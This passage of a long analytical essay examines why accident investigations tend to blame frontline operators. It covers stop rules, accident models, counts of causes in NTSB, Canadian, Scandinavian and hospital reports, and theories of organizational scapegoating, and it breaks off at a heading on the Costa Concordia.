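The pattern also varies between countries and workplaces. Gyekye's *Causal Attributions for Industrial Accidents* compared 209 Finnish participants with 320 victims, witnesses and supervisors in Ghana, and found that the Ghanaians gave more weight to context. The Finnish groups are exactly the same size as those in the 1992 study, so the data probably come from the same interviews and are not independent confirmation. *The influence of managerial safety practices and defensive communication climate* reports that how workers used the facts of an accident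 to explain it depended partly on how defensively their work group communicated. Employers may therefore be able to change how their staff explain accidents.

### Why the blame falls on operators in particular

People can blame a manager in hindsight as easily as an operator. Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that a book about the attack on Pearl Harbor influenced his research. It showed how hindsight had led people to blame the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals that were hard to pick out from the noise. Neither man was a frontline operator. The managers of the Herald of Free Enterprise could make a similar complaint, because jokes about a warning lamp look far worse after a ship has capsized for lack of one. But ships in their fleet had sailed with open doors before the disaster, so the case against them does not rest on hindsight alone.

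Individual blame can also move up the hierarchy. The psychologist James Reason pictured an accident as happening when holes line up in several layers of defence, including holes that managers made long before. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* warns that a superficial reading of this model encourages people simply to blame managers instead of operators. According to *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors*, official inquiries into healthcare scandals mostly stressed organizational failings, even when they were investigating wrongdoing by individual doctors.

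The experiments cannot explain why blame falls on operators rather than managers, because their questions determined whom or what participants judged. Baron and Hershey asked about the person who chose the operation, and Caplan and colleagues asked about the care, so participants in these two studies could not answer that the hospital had too few staff. Fischhoff's students were asked to judge only probabilities. To show that these biases favour managers, a researcher would have to describe an accident in which both the operator and the manager made mistakes, vary the outcome, and see whether a worse outcome increased blame for the operator more than for the manager.

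Operators are probably judged more harshly partly because their actions are close to the accident and easy to imagine otherwise. People can easily picture a pilot leaving a switch alone and everyone surviving. A different budget decision by a manager might have changed nothing, or might have mattered only in combination with other things. *Why digital health fails silently* points out that in hospital computing, the people who configure and update the software are remote from the clinicians who use it, both in time and within the organization.

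The records can also bias the judgement against the operator. *Unreliable numbers* gives the example of a device that mishandles a user's attempt to correct a typing error. Its log then shows the wrong number as the one the user entered, which makes the designer's fault look like the user's.

Blaming an individual is also easier and more satisfying than blaming an institution, as Reason argues and *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* repeats. Institutions can defend themselves, and some can protect their money or reputation by blaming an operator. In *Why Do We Blame?*, the safety writer Sidney Dekker cautions that it is easy to start thinking that power explains everything. An investigator with nothing to protect may still blame the operator, because the operator's action is the first cause found and nothing requires the investigator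 to look for another.

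## How an investigation decides where to stop

Every cause of an accident has causes of its own. A train driver may pass a red signal because low sun made it hard to read, and the signal may face the sun because an engineer put it there decades earlier to save money. An investigator can always ask "why" again, and the events themselves don't determine where to stop. The investigator therefore uses a stop rule, which is any rule, stated or not, for deciding that the last cause found is enough.

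Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concludes that the choice of a "root cause" depends on the rule for when to stop looking for causes. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) points out that an investigator who wants to hold someone responsible often stops on reaching someone suitable to blame. In most of the reports she studied on then-recent aerospace accidents involving software, the investigators had blamed someone, usually the operators, without finding out why the operators made their mistakes.

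### Rasmussen's stop rules

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave the standard account of how investigators decide where to stop. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality* (1991), he argued that finding causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic stop rule, and that this has ethical and legal implications. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) summarizes three such rules from his work. Investigators typically stop when they lack the information to go further, when they reach a familiar, abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they find a cause they know how to cure.

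Investigations often stop at an operator's mistake. Such a mistake is familiar, because everyone has forgotten or misread something, and abnormal, because a written procedure usually required something else. The employer can also respond cheaply by retraining the operator or adding a rule. Investigators tend to run out of information when they look beyond the operator. For example, a flight recorder may show which switch a pilot moved but not why the airline cut a training course five years earlier. Reason (1997) called two of the usual responses "blame and train" and "write another procedure". He thought they might not make an organization any safer, but that they relieved anxiety because people could see that someone had acted.

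Interviews with investigators partly support Rasmussen. *What you find is not always what you fix* drew on interviews with 22 investigators from different fields in Sweden and found that many investigations ended at "preventable causes", for which a practical remedy was available. These causes did not necessarily lie with the operator, since a new guard rail is also a practical remedy. In *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, most said they were free from pressure to follow a specific direction, though they also reported having rather few staff.

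If the aim is prevention, it is sensible to stop at a cause that someone can fix. But the available fixes depend on who is investigating. A ward manager can retrain a nurse within a week but may have no power to change the hospital's drug supplier.

### One medication error, four stopping points

Suppose a nurse on a night shift means to flush a patient's drip with salt water, but injects concentrated potassium chloride and the patient's heart stops. Two colleagues were off sick, so she had fourteen patients instead of eight and nobody to check the vial with her. The two drugs came in clear vials of the same size with the same blue cap, and the ward kept them in neighbouring drawers. The hospital had switched manufacturers three months earlier to save money, and the purchasing office had not shown the new vials to any nurse.

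An investigator could stop at any of four points in this invented case:

| Stopping point | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | She did not read the label | Retrain or discipline her |
| Ward staffing | She had too many patients and nobody to check the vial | Set a minimum number of nurses and pay for replacements |
| Packaging | Two very different drugs came in nearly identical vials | Change the caps and keep concentrated potassium off the ward |
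| Procurement | The hospital chose the vials on price without consulting nurses | Have nurses examine new packaging before the hospital buys it |

All four causes are real, and changing any of them might well have saved the patient, but the remedies are not equally useful. Retraining reaches one nurse, who is unlikely to forget this mistake anyway, while her colleagues go on using the same drawers. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000), an influential American report on medical error, warned that blaming an individual leaves the other contributing factors unchanged, so the same error is likely to recur. Keeping concentrated potassium off the ward would prevent this mix-up no matter who was on duty.

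A remedy further back in the chain of causes can prevent more kinds of accident, but it is less certain to have prevented this one. Consulting nurses about packaging could prevent mix-ups between many other drugs, but nurses looking at these vials in a well-lit office might have approved them. A cautious investigator therefore has an honest reason to name the nurse first, because her part in the death is the easiest to prove. A court may also look no further than the nurse, as critics complained when a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught in 2022 over a fatal drug mix-up.

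### How accident models direct the search

Investigators usually begin with an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. The model affects which questions they ask, and so how far back they look. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, observed in its *Loss Prevention Bulletin* that people rarely recognize these models explicitly, even though investigation methods depend on them.

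The simplest model is a linear chain, often pictured as falling dominoes, in which each event causes the next. An investigator works backwards from the harm to find, for example, that the patient died because of the potassium, which the nurse injected because she took the wrong vial. Leveson accepts that this works well for broken parts and fairly simple systems. But it favours events shortly before the accident, and conditions such as weak training or a long staff shortage are hard to fit into it. One of Leveson's lecture slides shows a ferry disaster much like that of the Herald of Free Enterprise as a chain of links that all concern the crew: someone overslept, a deckhand did not close the doors, the bosun did not check them and the captain was in a hurry.

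Even when everyone agrees on the events, investigators can connect them in different ways. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, asked to fly an approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo. A pilot then typed R into the navigation computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations of why the request led to the wrong turn. Two concern the pilots, who skipped a cross-check and did not verify the new course. The other five are:

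- The chart identified Rozo as R, but the computer did not.
- The computer did not warn the pilot that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest.
- The airline had not trained its pilots for duplicate identifiers.
- The company that supplied both the charts and the database had not told airlines how they differed.
- No worldwide standard governed such databases.

Each of the seven explanations is plausible, and Leveson argues that choosing only one may reveal more about the investigator than about the crash. Preventing a similar accident requires taking all seven into account.

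Reason's model of layered defences makes it harder for an investigation to stop at the operator. Reason distinguished active failures, such as the nurse's injection, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses created by earlier decisions about design, staffing, budgets or procedures that go unnoticed until an accident. An investigator who uses the model asks why each defence failed. In the invented case, the nurse's mistake explains only why the nurse's own check failed, so the investigator would also have to explain the failure of the other defences, including a second nurse's check, the hospital's review of new products and the difference between the vials.

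Leveson goes further by treating safety as a problem of control. In her model, regulators set limits for companies, managers set limits for staff, and staff control the equipment, while information about problems should travel back up. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, which can happen even if no part has broken. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. The software probably treated a brief signal from the unfolding landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but their designers had not allowed for how the two would interact.

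In the hospital case, an investigator using Leveson's model would ask who was supposed to keep concentrated potassium away from patients, what each of them knew, and why their control was not enough. If nurses had reported earlier near misses with the vials, for example, the investigator would check whether the reports reached the purchasing office. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, lecture notes on an investigation method based on this model, calls the opposite habit of believing in a single root cause "root cause seduction". This belief gives people an illusion of control, and they usually settle on operator error or a technical fault.

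*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight used complex linear models, which allow several lines of causes but still trace them forward to the accident. The manuals covered organizations and information as well as people and technology, so they did not direct investigators only to the operator. The researchers concluded that the causes an investigator finds reflect the model's assumptions, and that these causes typically become the specific problems to fix.

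Cedergren and Petersen found that, in practice, formal methods made little difference to the level at which investigators found causes. They analysed all 35 reports on train accidents and incidents, excluding trams and subways, that three Scandinavian investigation boards published in 2008 and 2009. At the two boards that always used a formal method, 72 and 68 per cent of the causes concerned equipment, physical processes or the actions of staff, compared with 78 per cent at the board that used no particular method. Causes concerning regulators, government or relations between organizations made up at most 5 per cent of the total at any board.

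This comparison is too small to settle the matter. The board without a formal method also wrote much shorter reports, with a median of 6 causes each, compared with 78 and 33 at the other two. None of the boards used Leveson's method, so the study could not show whether it would change the result. Cedergren and Petersen suggest that the investigators' experience mattered more. Most had technical or operational backgrounds, for example as train drivers or maintenance staff, and may have concentrated on the work they knew.

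### "Failed to" and "should have"

The wording of a report can add blame that the evidence does not support. "The nurse injected the drug without reading the label" describes what she did. "The nurse failed to read the label" also implies that she had a duty to read it and was able to. Both may be true, but the writer has asserted them without giving evidence.

Phrases such as "failed to" and "should have" are counterfactual, because they refer to something that did not happen. Many other things did not happen before the patient died, such as the pharmacist inspecting the drawers or the purchasing office asking for a sample. A writer who mentions only the unread label has already chosen whom to criticize.

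Cedergren and Petersen found that about 75 per cent of the causes in the Scandinavian reports were deviations or deficiencies, meaning departures from what the writer expected. These included broken equipment, but also statements such as one that a train driver "should have made sure" the brakes were working. Pressure, confusion and normal actions that combined badly together made up only about a quarter of the causes.

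Investigators need some counterfactuals. "If she had read the label, the patient would have lived" fairly shows that her omission was a cause, but it does not explain why she didn't read it. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, therefore treat a mistaken action as the starting point of an investigation. Dekker, in *The Field Guide*, advises investigators to work out why the action made sense to the person at the time. For example, the nurse may have reached into the same drawer hundreds of times and always found salt water.

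A careful writer can state the rule, what the nurse did and what she could see in separate sentences, and let readers judge whether she failed. Managers deserve the same care, because "management failed to provide enough staff" implies that management had the money to do so.

### An experiment with three reports of one accident

*Accident Report Interpretation* (2018) tested whether how someone reports an accident changes what readers want done about it. The researchers used a real 2017 accident on a London construction site. Two fitters were tightening bolts on a scaffold when one knocked off a 3.8-kilogram tool. It fell 16 metres through a gap and landed about three metres from another crew, but nobody was hurt.

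The participants were 93 staff of three construction companies, including engineers, managers and safety advisers. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three reports, so that 31 people read each version, and asked for three recommendations:

| Version | How it presented the accident | Recommendations aimed at people |
|---|---|---|
| Original company report | One linear story centred on the workers' errors | 27 (28 per cent) |
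| Systems report | Strengths and weaknesses of the briefing, personnel, equipment, work environment and task | 8 (8 per cent) |
| Multiple accounts | Each person's own story in full, with the constraints they described | 5 (5 per cent) |

Recommendations aimed at people included retraining as well as discipline. Only readers of the original report proposed punishment. They did so in four recommendations, including one to dismiss the fitters immediately. The original report made blame more likely, but its readers still aimed nearly three-quarters of their recommendations at equipment, procedures or other parts of the system.

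The experiment cannot show that wording alone caused the difference, because the versions also contained different facts. The original mentioned that the most suitable wrench was unavailable for "commercial reasons", but the other two gave more background. Isolating the effect of words such as "failed" would require changing only those words and keeping every fact the same. The statistical test also treated the recommendations as independent, although each reader gave three, so it probably overstated the certainty of the result. One of the researchers wrote the second and third versions, worked for one of the companies and classified the answers, though without knowing which version each came from. A second person's classifications agreed closely with the researcher's.

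Even so, the mixture of style and fact is fairly realistic. An investigator who stops at the fitters has little reason to write much about how the company bought its tools, so readers never learn of problems they might have wanted to fix.

### Whether systemic analysis ever ends

Some safety specialists think investigators now look too far from the operator. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* argues that investigations focus too much on management and regulation and should return some effort to the human in control. It also criticizes Reason's model because investigators identify latent conditions in hindsight. This is a serious problem because almost every hospital has a staff shortage or an awkwardly arranged drug drawer, and most of these conditions never lead to a death.

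The purchasing office's decision also had causes, such as the hospital's budget, which depended on ministers and voters. If every stopping point is a choice, a critic can ask why blaming the purchasing office is less arbitrary than blaming the nurse. Investigators also have limited time and staff. None of the three Scandinavian boards had more than four dedicated railway investigators, and they were supposed to finish a report within twelve months.

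In *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (2015), Barry Strauch, who worked for the NTSB, was wary of explaining accidents by a poor "safety culture" because researchers do not agree on what the term means or how to measure it. He cited a ship that struck a highway bridge although its company had exceeded several regulatory requirements and audits had found only minor faults. He proposed that investigators identify particular errors by the company and explain how each one was connected to the accident.

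Strauch's proposal gives the search a reasonable limit. The investigator can include the decision to buy the new vials, because without it those vials would not have been in the drawer. The national health budget is a much weaker candidate cause if other hospitals with similar budgets bought vials that nurses could tell apart. The investigator still has to use some judgement, but can explain it, and readers can challenge the explanation. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 stated that it would look beyond the physical cause to NASA's organization.

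Explaining a mistake does not excuse it. Even if working conditions explain the nurse's mistake and a tight budget explains the manager's, people may still have to answer for the death. Each person's excuse depends on their control, knowledge and authority. A manager who ignored three complaints about the vials has a weaker excuse than one who never heard of them. Looking further back can therefore add people who must answer for an accident.

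The worry is more justified when many people each contributed a little. Six managers might each have made a small, defensible cut to the ward's staffing, so that none deserves much blame even though the ward became unsafe. The hospital itself would then have to answer for the result, although prosecutors may find it very hard to convict an organization, as they did in the Herald case.

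## How often official reports blame operators

Critics often claim that official reports attribute most accidents to human error, and that an inquiry ends as soon as it has found someone to blame. Holloway, a NASA research engineer, and Johnson, a professor of computing at Glasgow, had often heard these claims at safety conferences. They tested both against the reports of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*.

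### 114 major accident reports

They collected every full report on a major accident that the NTSB adopted between 1996 and 2004. Each report contains a short statement of the probable cause, often with contributing factors. Working separately, they split these statements into single causes and sorted the causes into nine categories, which they later merged into four groups. "Individuals" covered human error and poor maintenance, and "organizations" covered companies and regulators. "Equipment" covered breakdowns, design and manufacturing, and "other" covered the environment and undetermined causes. Human error meant mistakes by people such as flight crews and train drivers, while a manager's mistake counted as a company cause.

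In one case, a motorcoach ran off an interstate highway at Victor, New York, in June 2002 and rolled over. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver falling asleep after deliberately not getting enough rest. The contributing factors included a second driver, who did nothing to stop his exhausted colleague, and poor supervision by the bus company Arrow Line and its parent, Coach USA. The passengers had no restraints, which made the accident more severe. One of the researchers coded these findings as two human errors, two company causes and one design cause.

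Across the 114 reports, individuals accounted for 31 or 32 per cent of the causes and organizations for 49 or 50 per cent, depending on who was coding. Only 15 or 16 reports cited an individual but no organization, while 33 or 40 cited an organization but no individual. If investigators habitually stopped at the operator, reports that cite an individual but no organization should be common. Holloway and Johnson concluded that NTSB investigators were, if anything, reluctant to stop until they had found a cause other than someone's mistake.

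The results varied a good deal between kinds of transport. The ranges in this table show where the two researchers differed:

| Mode | Reports | Individuals (% of causes) | Organizations (% of causes) | Reports citing individuals but no organization | Reports citing organizations but no individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 30 | 42–43 | 44–47 | 9 | 7–8 |
| Highway | 21 | 31–36 | 42–44 | 0 | 3–4 |
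| Rail | 28 | 30–36 | 48–54 | 3–5 | 7–9 |
| Marine | 16 | 24–29 | 51–54 | 2–3 | 6–7 |
| Pipeline | 11 | 9–21 | 68–71 | 0 | 5–8 |
| Hazardous materials | 8 | 14 | 67–71 | 0 | 4–5 |

Aviation and highway reports cite individuals much more often than pipeline reports do. This is probably because a pilot or driver is operating the vehicle when it crashes, so investigators nearly always have a final action to examine. A pipeline has no driver, and a pipe may corrode for years before it bursts, which leads investigators to the company that should have inspected it. Even in these major investigations, three in ten aviation reports cited an individual but no company or regulator, and aviation supplied more than half of all such reports.

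The published highway figures contain a mistake. One researcher found individual causes in 76 per cent of the 21 reports, or 16 reports, and organizational causes in the same number. The number of reports citing only individual causes should therefore equal the number citing only organizational causes, but the published numbers are zero and four. The figures for all 114 reports fail the same check by one report for one researcher and three for the other, which is too few to change the overall result.

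### Where the 70 to 80 per cent comes from

People often say that human error causes 70 or 80 per cent of accidents. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006), a study for the FAA, puts the figure for aviation at 60 to 80 per cent, but describes these accidents as due "at least in part" to human error. People tend to drop that qualification when they repeat the figure. An article by Mark in Flying magazine, for example, describes pilots as the cause of about 75 per cent of accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private and light-aircraft flying.

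These figures can be correct even if operators account for only a third of causes, because they measure the share of accidents that involve an operator's error. Suppose ten crashes have four causes each, and in seven of them one cause is a driver's mistake. Driver error then appears in 70 per cent of the crashes but makes up only 7 of the 40 causes, or 17.5 per cent.

The highway reports show the same effect. One researcher found 95 causes in the 21 reports, about four and a half per report, and 29 of them (31 per cent) were human errors. But those errors were spread over 15 reports, so human error appeared in 71 per cent of the accidents. The other researcher found 29 human errors among 85 causes (34 per cent), in 14 of the 21 reports (67 per cent).

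Counting organizations in the same way gives an even higher figure. A company or regulator appeared in 76 or 81 per cent of the highway reports, and in 77 or 83 per cent of all 114 reports. If human error causes 70 per cent of highway accidents, then by the same reasoning organizations cause nearly 80 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 because most accidents are counted in both. The popular claim misleads people who assume that only the remaining 20 or 30 per cent of accidents involve companies, regulators or equipment.

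Counting causes has its own weakness, because the total depends on how the coder divides a sentence. The NTSB criticized Arrow Line and Coach USA in a single phrase, which was counted as two company causes because it named two companies. The wording can also be ambiguous. After a truck hit a school bus near Mountainburg, Arkansas, in 2001, the NTSB attributed the collision to the truck driver's "inability to stop", which it blamed on badly maintained brakes. One researcher counted this as driver error, while the other thought it did not criticize the driver at all.

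### Who gets the probable cause

A count that adds probable causes to contributing factors also hides which of them went to the operator. The highway figures, the only ones that Holloway and Johnson broke down by rank, show a clear difference:

| Rank in the NTSB report | Individuals | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | 22–23 | 15–19 |
| Contributing factor | 9 | 21–22 |

Individuals outnumber organizations among the probable causes, which attract most of the publicity. Organizations lead overall only because they dominate the contributing factors. In the Victor accident, the report listed the sleeping driver as the probable cause and his employers only as contributors. *Distribution of Causes in Selected US Aviation Accident Reports*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, also found that wider issues such as management and regulation were more likely to be contributing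 factors.

The ranking may be fair in a given case. A driver who deliberately goes without sleep, for example, has a lot of control over whether he crashes. But a reader who remembers only the probable cause will judge operators more harshly than the full report supports.

A count of the causes cited in reports doesn't show how thoroughly investigators examined the organization. "Failure to provide adequate oversight" counts as a company cause even if nobody found out why the oversight was poor. Strauch observed that investigators of operational accidents had rarely addressed a company's safety culture directly, though he had doubts about the concept.

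The researchers counted maintenance as an individual cause, although companies often decide how much maintenance to do and mechanics are not frontline operators. This choice worked against the study's conclusion by raising the individuals' share, but not by much in the highway reports, where maintenance accounted for only two or three causes.

### Less prominent accidents

The more serious limitation is that the study covers only major accidents. The NTSB covers most others in short documents called briefs, which Holloway and Johnson excluded and made no claim about. Their sample had 30 aviation reports from nine years, whereas the United States had about 117 commercial aviation accidents a year in the period Shappell and colleagues studied.

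Those researchers used the NTSB's findings on commercial accidents from 1990 to 2002, whether or not the accident had received a major report. Six pilots classified each human cause the NTSB had listed and were told not to add any of their own. Human factors specialists then checked the results. The sample contained 1,020 accidents, 181 involving airlines and 839 involving commuter flights or air taxis.

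In 56.5 per cent of these accidents the crew made at least one skill-based error, meaning a slip in a practised task such as maintaining airspeed or looking out for other aircraft. Poor decisions appeared in 36.7 per cent and rule violations in 23.1 per cent. The largest organizational category, which included inadequate procedures and weak oversight of operations, appeared in only 4.9 per cent. Together, the supervisory and organizational categories applied to at most about 10 per cent of the accidents.

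This contrasts sharply with the major aviation reports, 63 per cent of which cited an organization. The sample explains part of the gap, since the researchers had dropped the third of accidents that involved no error by a crew or supervisor. But more than half of the major aviation reports that cited an individual also cited an organization, so the selection cannot explain most of it. The classification scheme also had no separate level for regulators, whom Holloway and Johnson counted as organizations.

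The most likely remaining explanation is that investigators spend less time on ordinary accidents and do less to look for causes beyond the crew. Consistent with this, the category for procedures and oversight appeared in 11.6 per cent of airline accidents but only 3.5 per cent of commuter and air taxi accidents. Small air taxi firms may also have fewer managers and procedures for investigators to criticize.

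Some of the pilots had done something seriously wrong. In commuter accidents at night or in poor weather, nearly a third of the violations involved deliberately flying into cloud under rules that require pilots to see where they are going. Blaming a pilot for this is not scapegoating in itself, but the employer may have pressed the pilot to complete the flight.

### Another national agency

Canada's Transportation Safety Board is independent, like the NTSB, but its reports gave a different result. Johnson and Holloway's *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports* applied much the same method to 27 of the board's aviation reports published between 1996 and 2002. The board lists causes and contributing factors together, so Johnson and Holloway had to decide which were which.

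One researcher classified 31 of 53 probable causes as human error, and the other classified 33 of 44 that way. Company management accounted for one probable cause in the first count and none in the second, though it made up more than a quarter of the contributing factors. The researchers ranked the causes themselves, but without that ranking human error still made up about 45 per cent of everything they counted. Management and regulation together made up 18 per cent in one count and 24 per cent in the other. The researchers saw no decline in the number of human errors over the seven years, even though systemic theories of accidents had become popular.

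With so few reports, a single one can change the totals. Both researchers found five human errors in the report on a crew that had continued descending through cloud to 100 feet without seeing the runway. Half of all the management factors in one researcher's count came from another report. In their later paper on the NTSB, Holloway and Johnson cited the Canadian study as evidence that organizational and other systemic factors outnumber simple human errors. The study's figures may support this, but only if equipment and design faults count as systemic.

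Causes at the level of regulators and government were rare in the 35 Scandinavian railway reports that Cedergren and Petersen analysed, as they were in the Canadian reports. The NTSB's major reports are therefore a poor guide to what other independent agencies do.

### Hospitals that investigate themselves

Hospitals usually investigate their own accidents. In the United States, most use root cause analysis, in which a small team looks for the factors behind an injury or death and proposes remedies. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required this analysis after the most serious events.

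Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed 302 analyses that a large teaching hospital in New York State carried out between 2001 and 2008. A typical team had six to eight members, including a quality officer and senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved, and met once or twice. After setting aside the cases in which the team had proposed no action, the researchers had 106 analyses with 499 remedies. (Their abstract gives 731, but the percentages match the lower number.)

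| Type of remedy | Number | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 20.0 |
| Change of process | 98 | 19.6 |
| Reinforcement of an existing policy | 76 | 15.2 |
| Change of policy | 44 | 8.8 |
| Counselling | 34 | 6.8 |
| Change to the physical environment | 24 | 4.8 |
| Change to computer systems | 23 | 4.6 |
| All other types | 100 | 20.0 |

Training and reminders of existing policy made up 35 per cent of the remedies, or 42 per cent with counselling included. In one case a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators judged the hospital's sponge-counting policy effective "as written despite this occurrence", attributed the event partly to human error, and proposed emphasizing the policy again at staff meetings. Objects left inside patients led to 25 of the 302 analyses, and such cases continued throughout the eight years.

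These figures measure where hospitals directed their remedies, which is not quite the same as whom they blamed. A hospital can retrain staff without blaming anyone. But reminding staff to follow a policy implies that the problem was their conduct rather than the policy.

Later reviews elsewhere suggest that this hospital was not unusual. *Our first review* found that about 46 per cent of root causes in Hong Kong's public hospitals concerned staff behaviour, such as violations or lapses of concentration, and that some reports identified no other kind of cause. Staff interviewed for *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* complained that root cause analysis ignored recommendations about the wider system, although this view was more common among people who did not conduct investigations.

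The largest recent count comes from Australia. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations of the most harmful incidents in three states during 2022 and 2023. In almost every report, the investigators stated that they had taken a systems approach. Yet 677 of the 1,458 classifications of contributing factors (46 per cent) concerned people, and only 19 per cent concerned the organization. The researchers rated 6 per cent of the recommendations as strong, meaning they relied little on staff changing their behaviour.

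The Australian category of "person" is broader than staff error, because it includes the patient's medical condition and communication within the team. Factors specific to staff, such as their decisions, made up 17 per cent of the total. Only 32 investigations cited people and nothing else, or 14 per cent of those that identified any factor. That is about the same as the share of major NTSB reports that cited individuals without organizations, but the tests differ. A hospital report that criticized a nurse and a local protocol would not count as citing only people, while a comparable NTSB report that named no company or regulator would count as citing individuals without organizations.

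### Which investigators look past the operator

The NTSB's major investigations generally looked beyond the operator for causes, at least up to 2004, although the agency still tended to rank the operator above other causes in highway accidents. Holden's complaint that person-centred approaches still prevail is more convincing for ordinary aviation accidents and for the Canadian reports. It is partly convincing for hospitals, which direct many of their remedies at staff, although most of their reports mention something besides the people involved.

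Independent investigators are probably more likely to look beyond the operator. The leaders of a department often sit on the team that investigates it, and a finding about staffing or equipment may criticize their own decisions. Bowditch and colleagues add that health services sometimes discourage investigators from making recommendations that go beyond the service itself. But independence is not enough, because the NTSB investigated both the air taxi accidents and the major ones. Time, staff and public attention also seem to matter, so an air taxi pilot whose crash gets little publicity is less likely than an airline crew to have the employer's role examined.

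None of these researchers had an independent measure of how much each operator had contributed to the accident, so the counts can show where investigators looked but not whether a particular operator was blamed more than they deserved. The counts also leave out dismissals and prosecutions, which may single out the operator even after a balanced report.

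## What organizations and governments gain from blaming an operator

After an accident, the employer that decides whether to dismiss the operator may itself face lawsuits, repair bills and bad publicity. Blaming the operator can reduce some of these problems. But the benefits vary by organization, and a finding that helps an aircraft's manufacturer may do little for the airline that flew it.

| Gain | Who receives it | How blaming the operator helps |
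|---|---|---|
| Lower legal exposure | The company, its insurers and its managers | A single culprit draws attention away from negligence by managers |
| Avoided redesign costs | Manufacturers and owners of equipment | Retraining one person costs less than altering a fleet |
| Protected reputations | Executives, ministers and heads of agencies | The failure seems to have happened below them |
| Reassurance | Passengers and patients, and the officials who answer to them | The danger seems to have gone with the culprit |
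| Confidence in a technology | A whole industry and the regulators who approved its equipment | The equipment seems sound and only its user at fault |

The legal benefit is easy to exaggerate. An airline that blames its own pilot usually still owes compensation to the passengers' families, though it may avoid a criminal charge or extra damages for misconduct by its managers. The aircraft's manufacturer gains more from a finding of pilot error, because it did not employ the pilot.

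A finding of operator error can also spare the manufacturer a redesign. If a confusing switch caused the crash, every aircraft with that switch may need work, whereas carelessness by the pilot calls for little more than a training notice. Rival manufacturers with similar switches benefit too.

Leaders can gain from scapegoating even when their organization does not. In *The Scapegoat as an Instrument of Organizational Rationality*, Catino (2023) points out that it benefits managers personally, because their reputations suffer if people associate them with a tainted organization. A chief executive close to retirement may leave with a good reputation by blaming a crew, while the hazard remains at the company.

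The public gains least, because passengers are no safer if other captains go on doing what the culprit did.

### Theories of blame avoidance

In 1983 the Italian sociologist Giuseppe Bonazzi, who was among the first to study scapegoating inside organizations, published a comparison of public administration in Italy and France. According to *Scapegoating in the Organization* (Djabi and Sitte de Longueval, 2020), he connected scapegoating with a crisis in the legitimacy of those in power. The paper also draws on his work for the idea that colleagues may accuse the person officially responsible for an incident while knowing that this person could not have foreseen or prevented it. On this theory, blame follows formal duty, especially when people already doubt their leaders' right to lead. The target can therefore be a senior official as well as a clerk.

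Political scientists call officials' efforts to keep responsibility for a failure away from themselves blame avoidance. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. He listed finding a scapegoat as one of their methods. His theory predicts that after a rail crash a minister will first try to escape responsibility, even if an expensive repair would earn some credit later.

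Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), sorted the ways officials avoid blame into three groups. They can argue about what happened, arrange for someone else to be formally in charge, or adopt procedures that leave them little to answer for. They can do the last two long before any accident. For example, a ministry may hand track maintenance to a contractor, or a hospital may require nurses to check every vial twice. When something goes wrong, the contractor or the nurse is already responsible on paper. The Herald of Free Enterprise's standing orders similarly placed responsibility on the crew, whatever the reason for writing them.

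Hood also distinguished "blame makers" from "blame takers". *Blame Games in the Political Sphere* applies this distinction to politics, dividing participants into incumbents and the opponents who attack their handling of a controversy. An opposition party has little to gain from proving a train driver guilty, so political conflict can push blame upwards. Hinterleitner (2022) describes political institutions as channels for blame. *Policy Controversies and Political Blame Games* (2020) compared fifteen political conflicts over blame in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States and concluded that each democracy manages them in its own way. These conflicts concerned policy, including failed infrastructure projects and food scandals, so the conclusions may not hold for a single crash.

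According to Catino's theory, which covers organizations of every kind, an organization that faces legal penalties and heavy costs after something bad happens will identify one or a few people as the culprits. This usually reduces the penalty or the stigma. The alternative is to admit responsibility and pay for improvements. Catino expects scapegoating most often when the media amplify the event. But he developed the theory mainly from cases in which someone did become a scapegoat, and those cases cannot show how many organizations in the same position admitted fault.

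An organization also needs an opportunity to shift the blame. Roulet and Pichler (2020) argue in *Blame Game Theory* that ambiguity provides it. Moral ambiguity, or doubt about whether anyone did wrong, lets an organization deny misconduct. Attributional ambiguity, or doubt about who was responsible, lets it accuse someone else. Their examples include the French bank Société Générale, which held the trader Jérôme Kerviel responsible for a loss of €4.9 billion, and Volkswagen, whose top executives blamed lower-level employees for the company's cheating on emissions tests. Employees can also use this ambiguity against their employer by becoming whistleblowers.

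After most accidents, it is clear that something went badly wrong but much less clear who was responsible. Under Roulet and Pichler's theory, organizations can therefore be expected to accuse someone more often than they deny that there was a failure. The theory should be applied to accidents with care, though, because it concerns accusations of misconduct, which Roulet and Pichler regard as deliberate, and few operators mean to cause an accident.

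### The Costa Concordia

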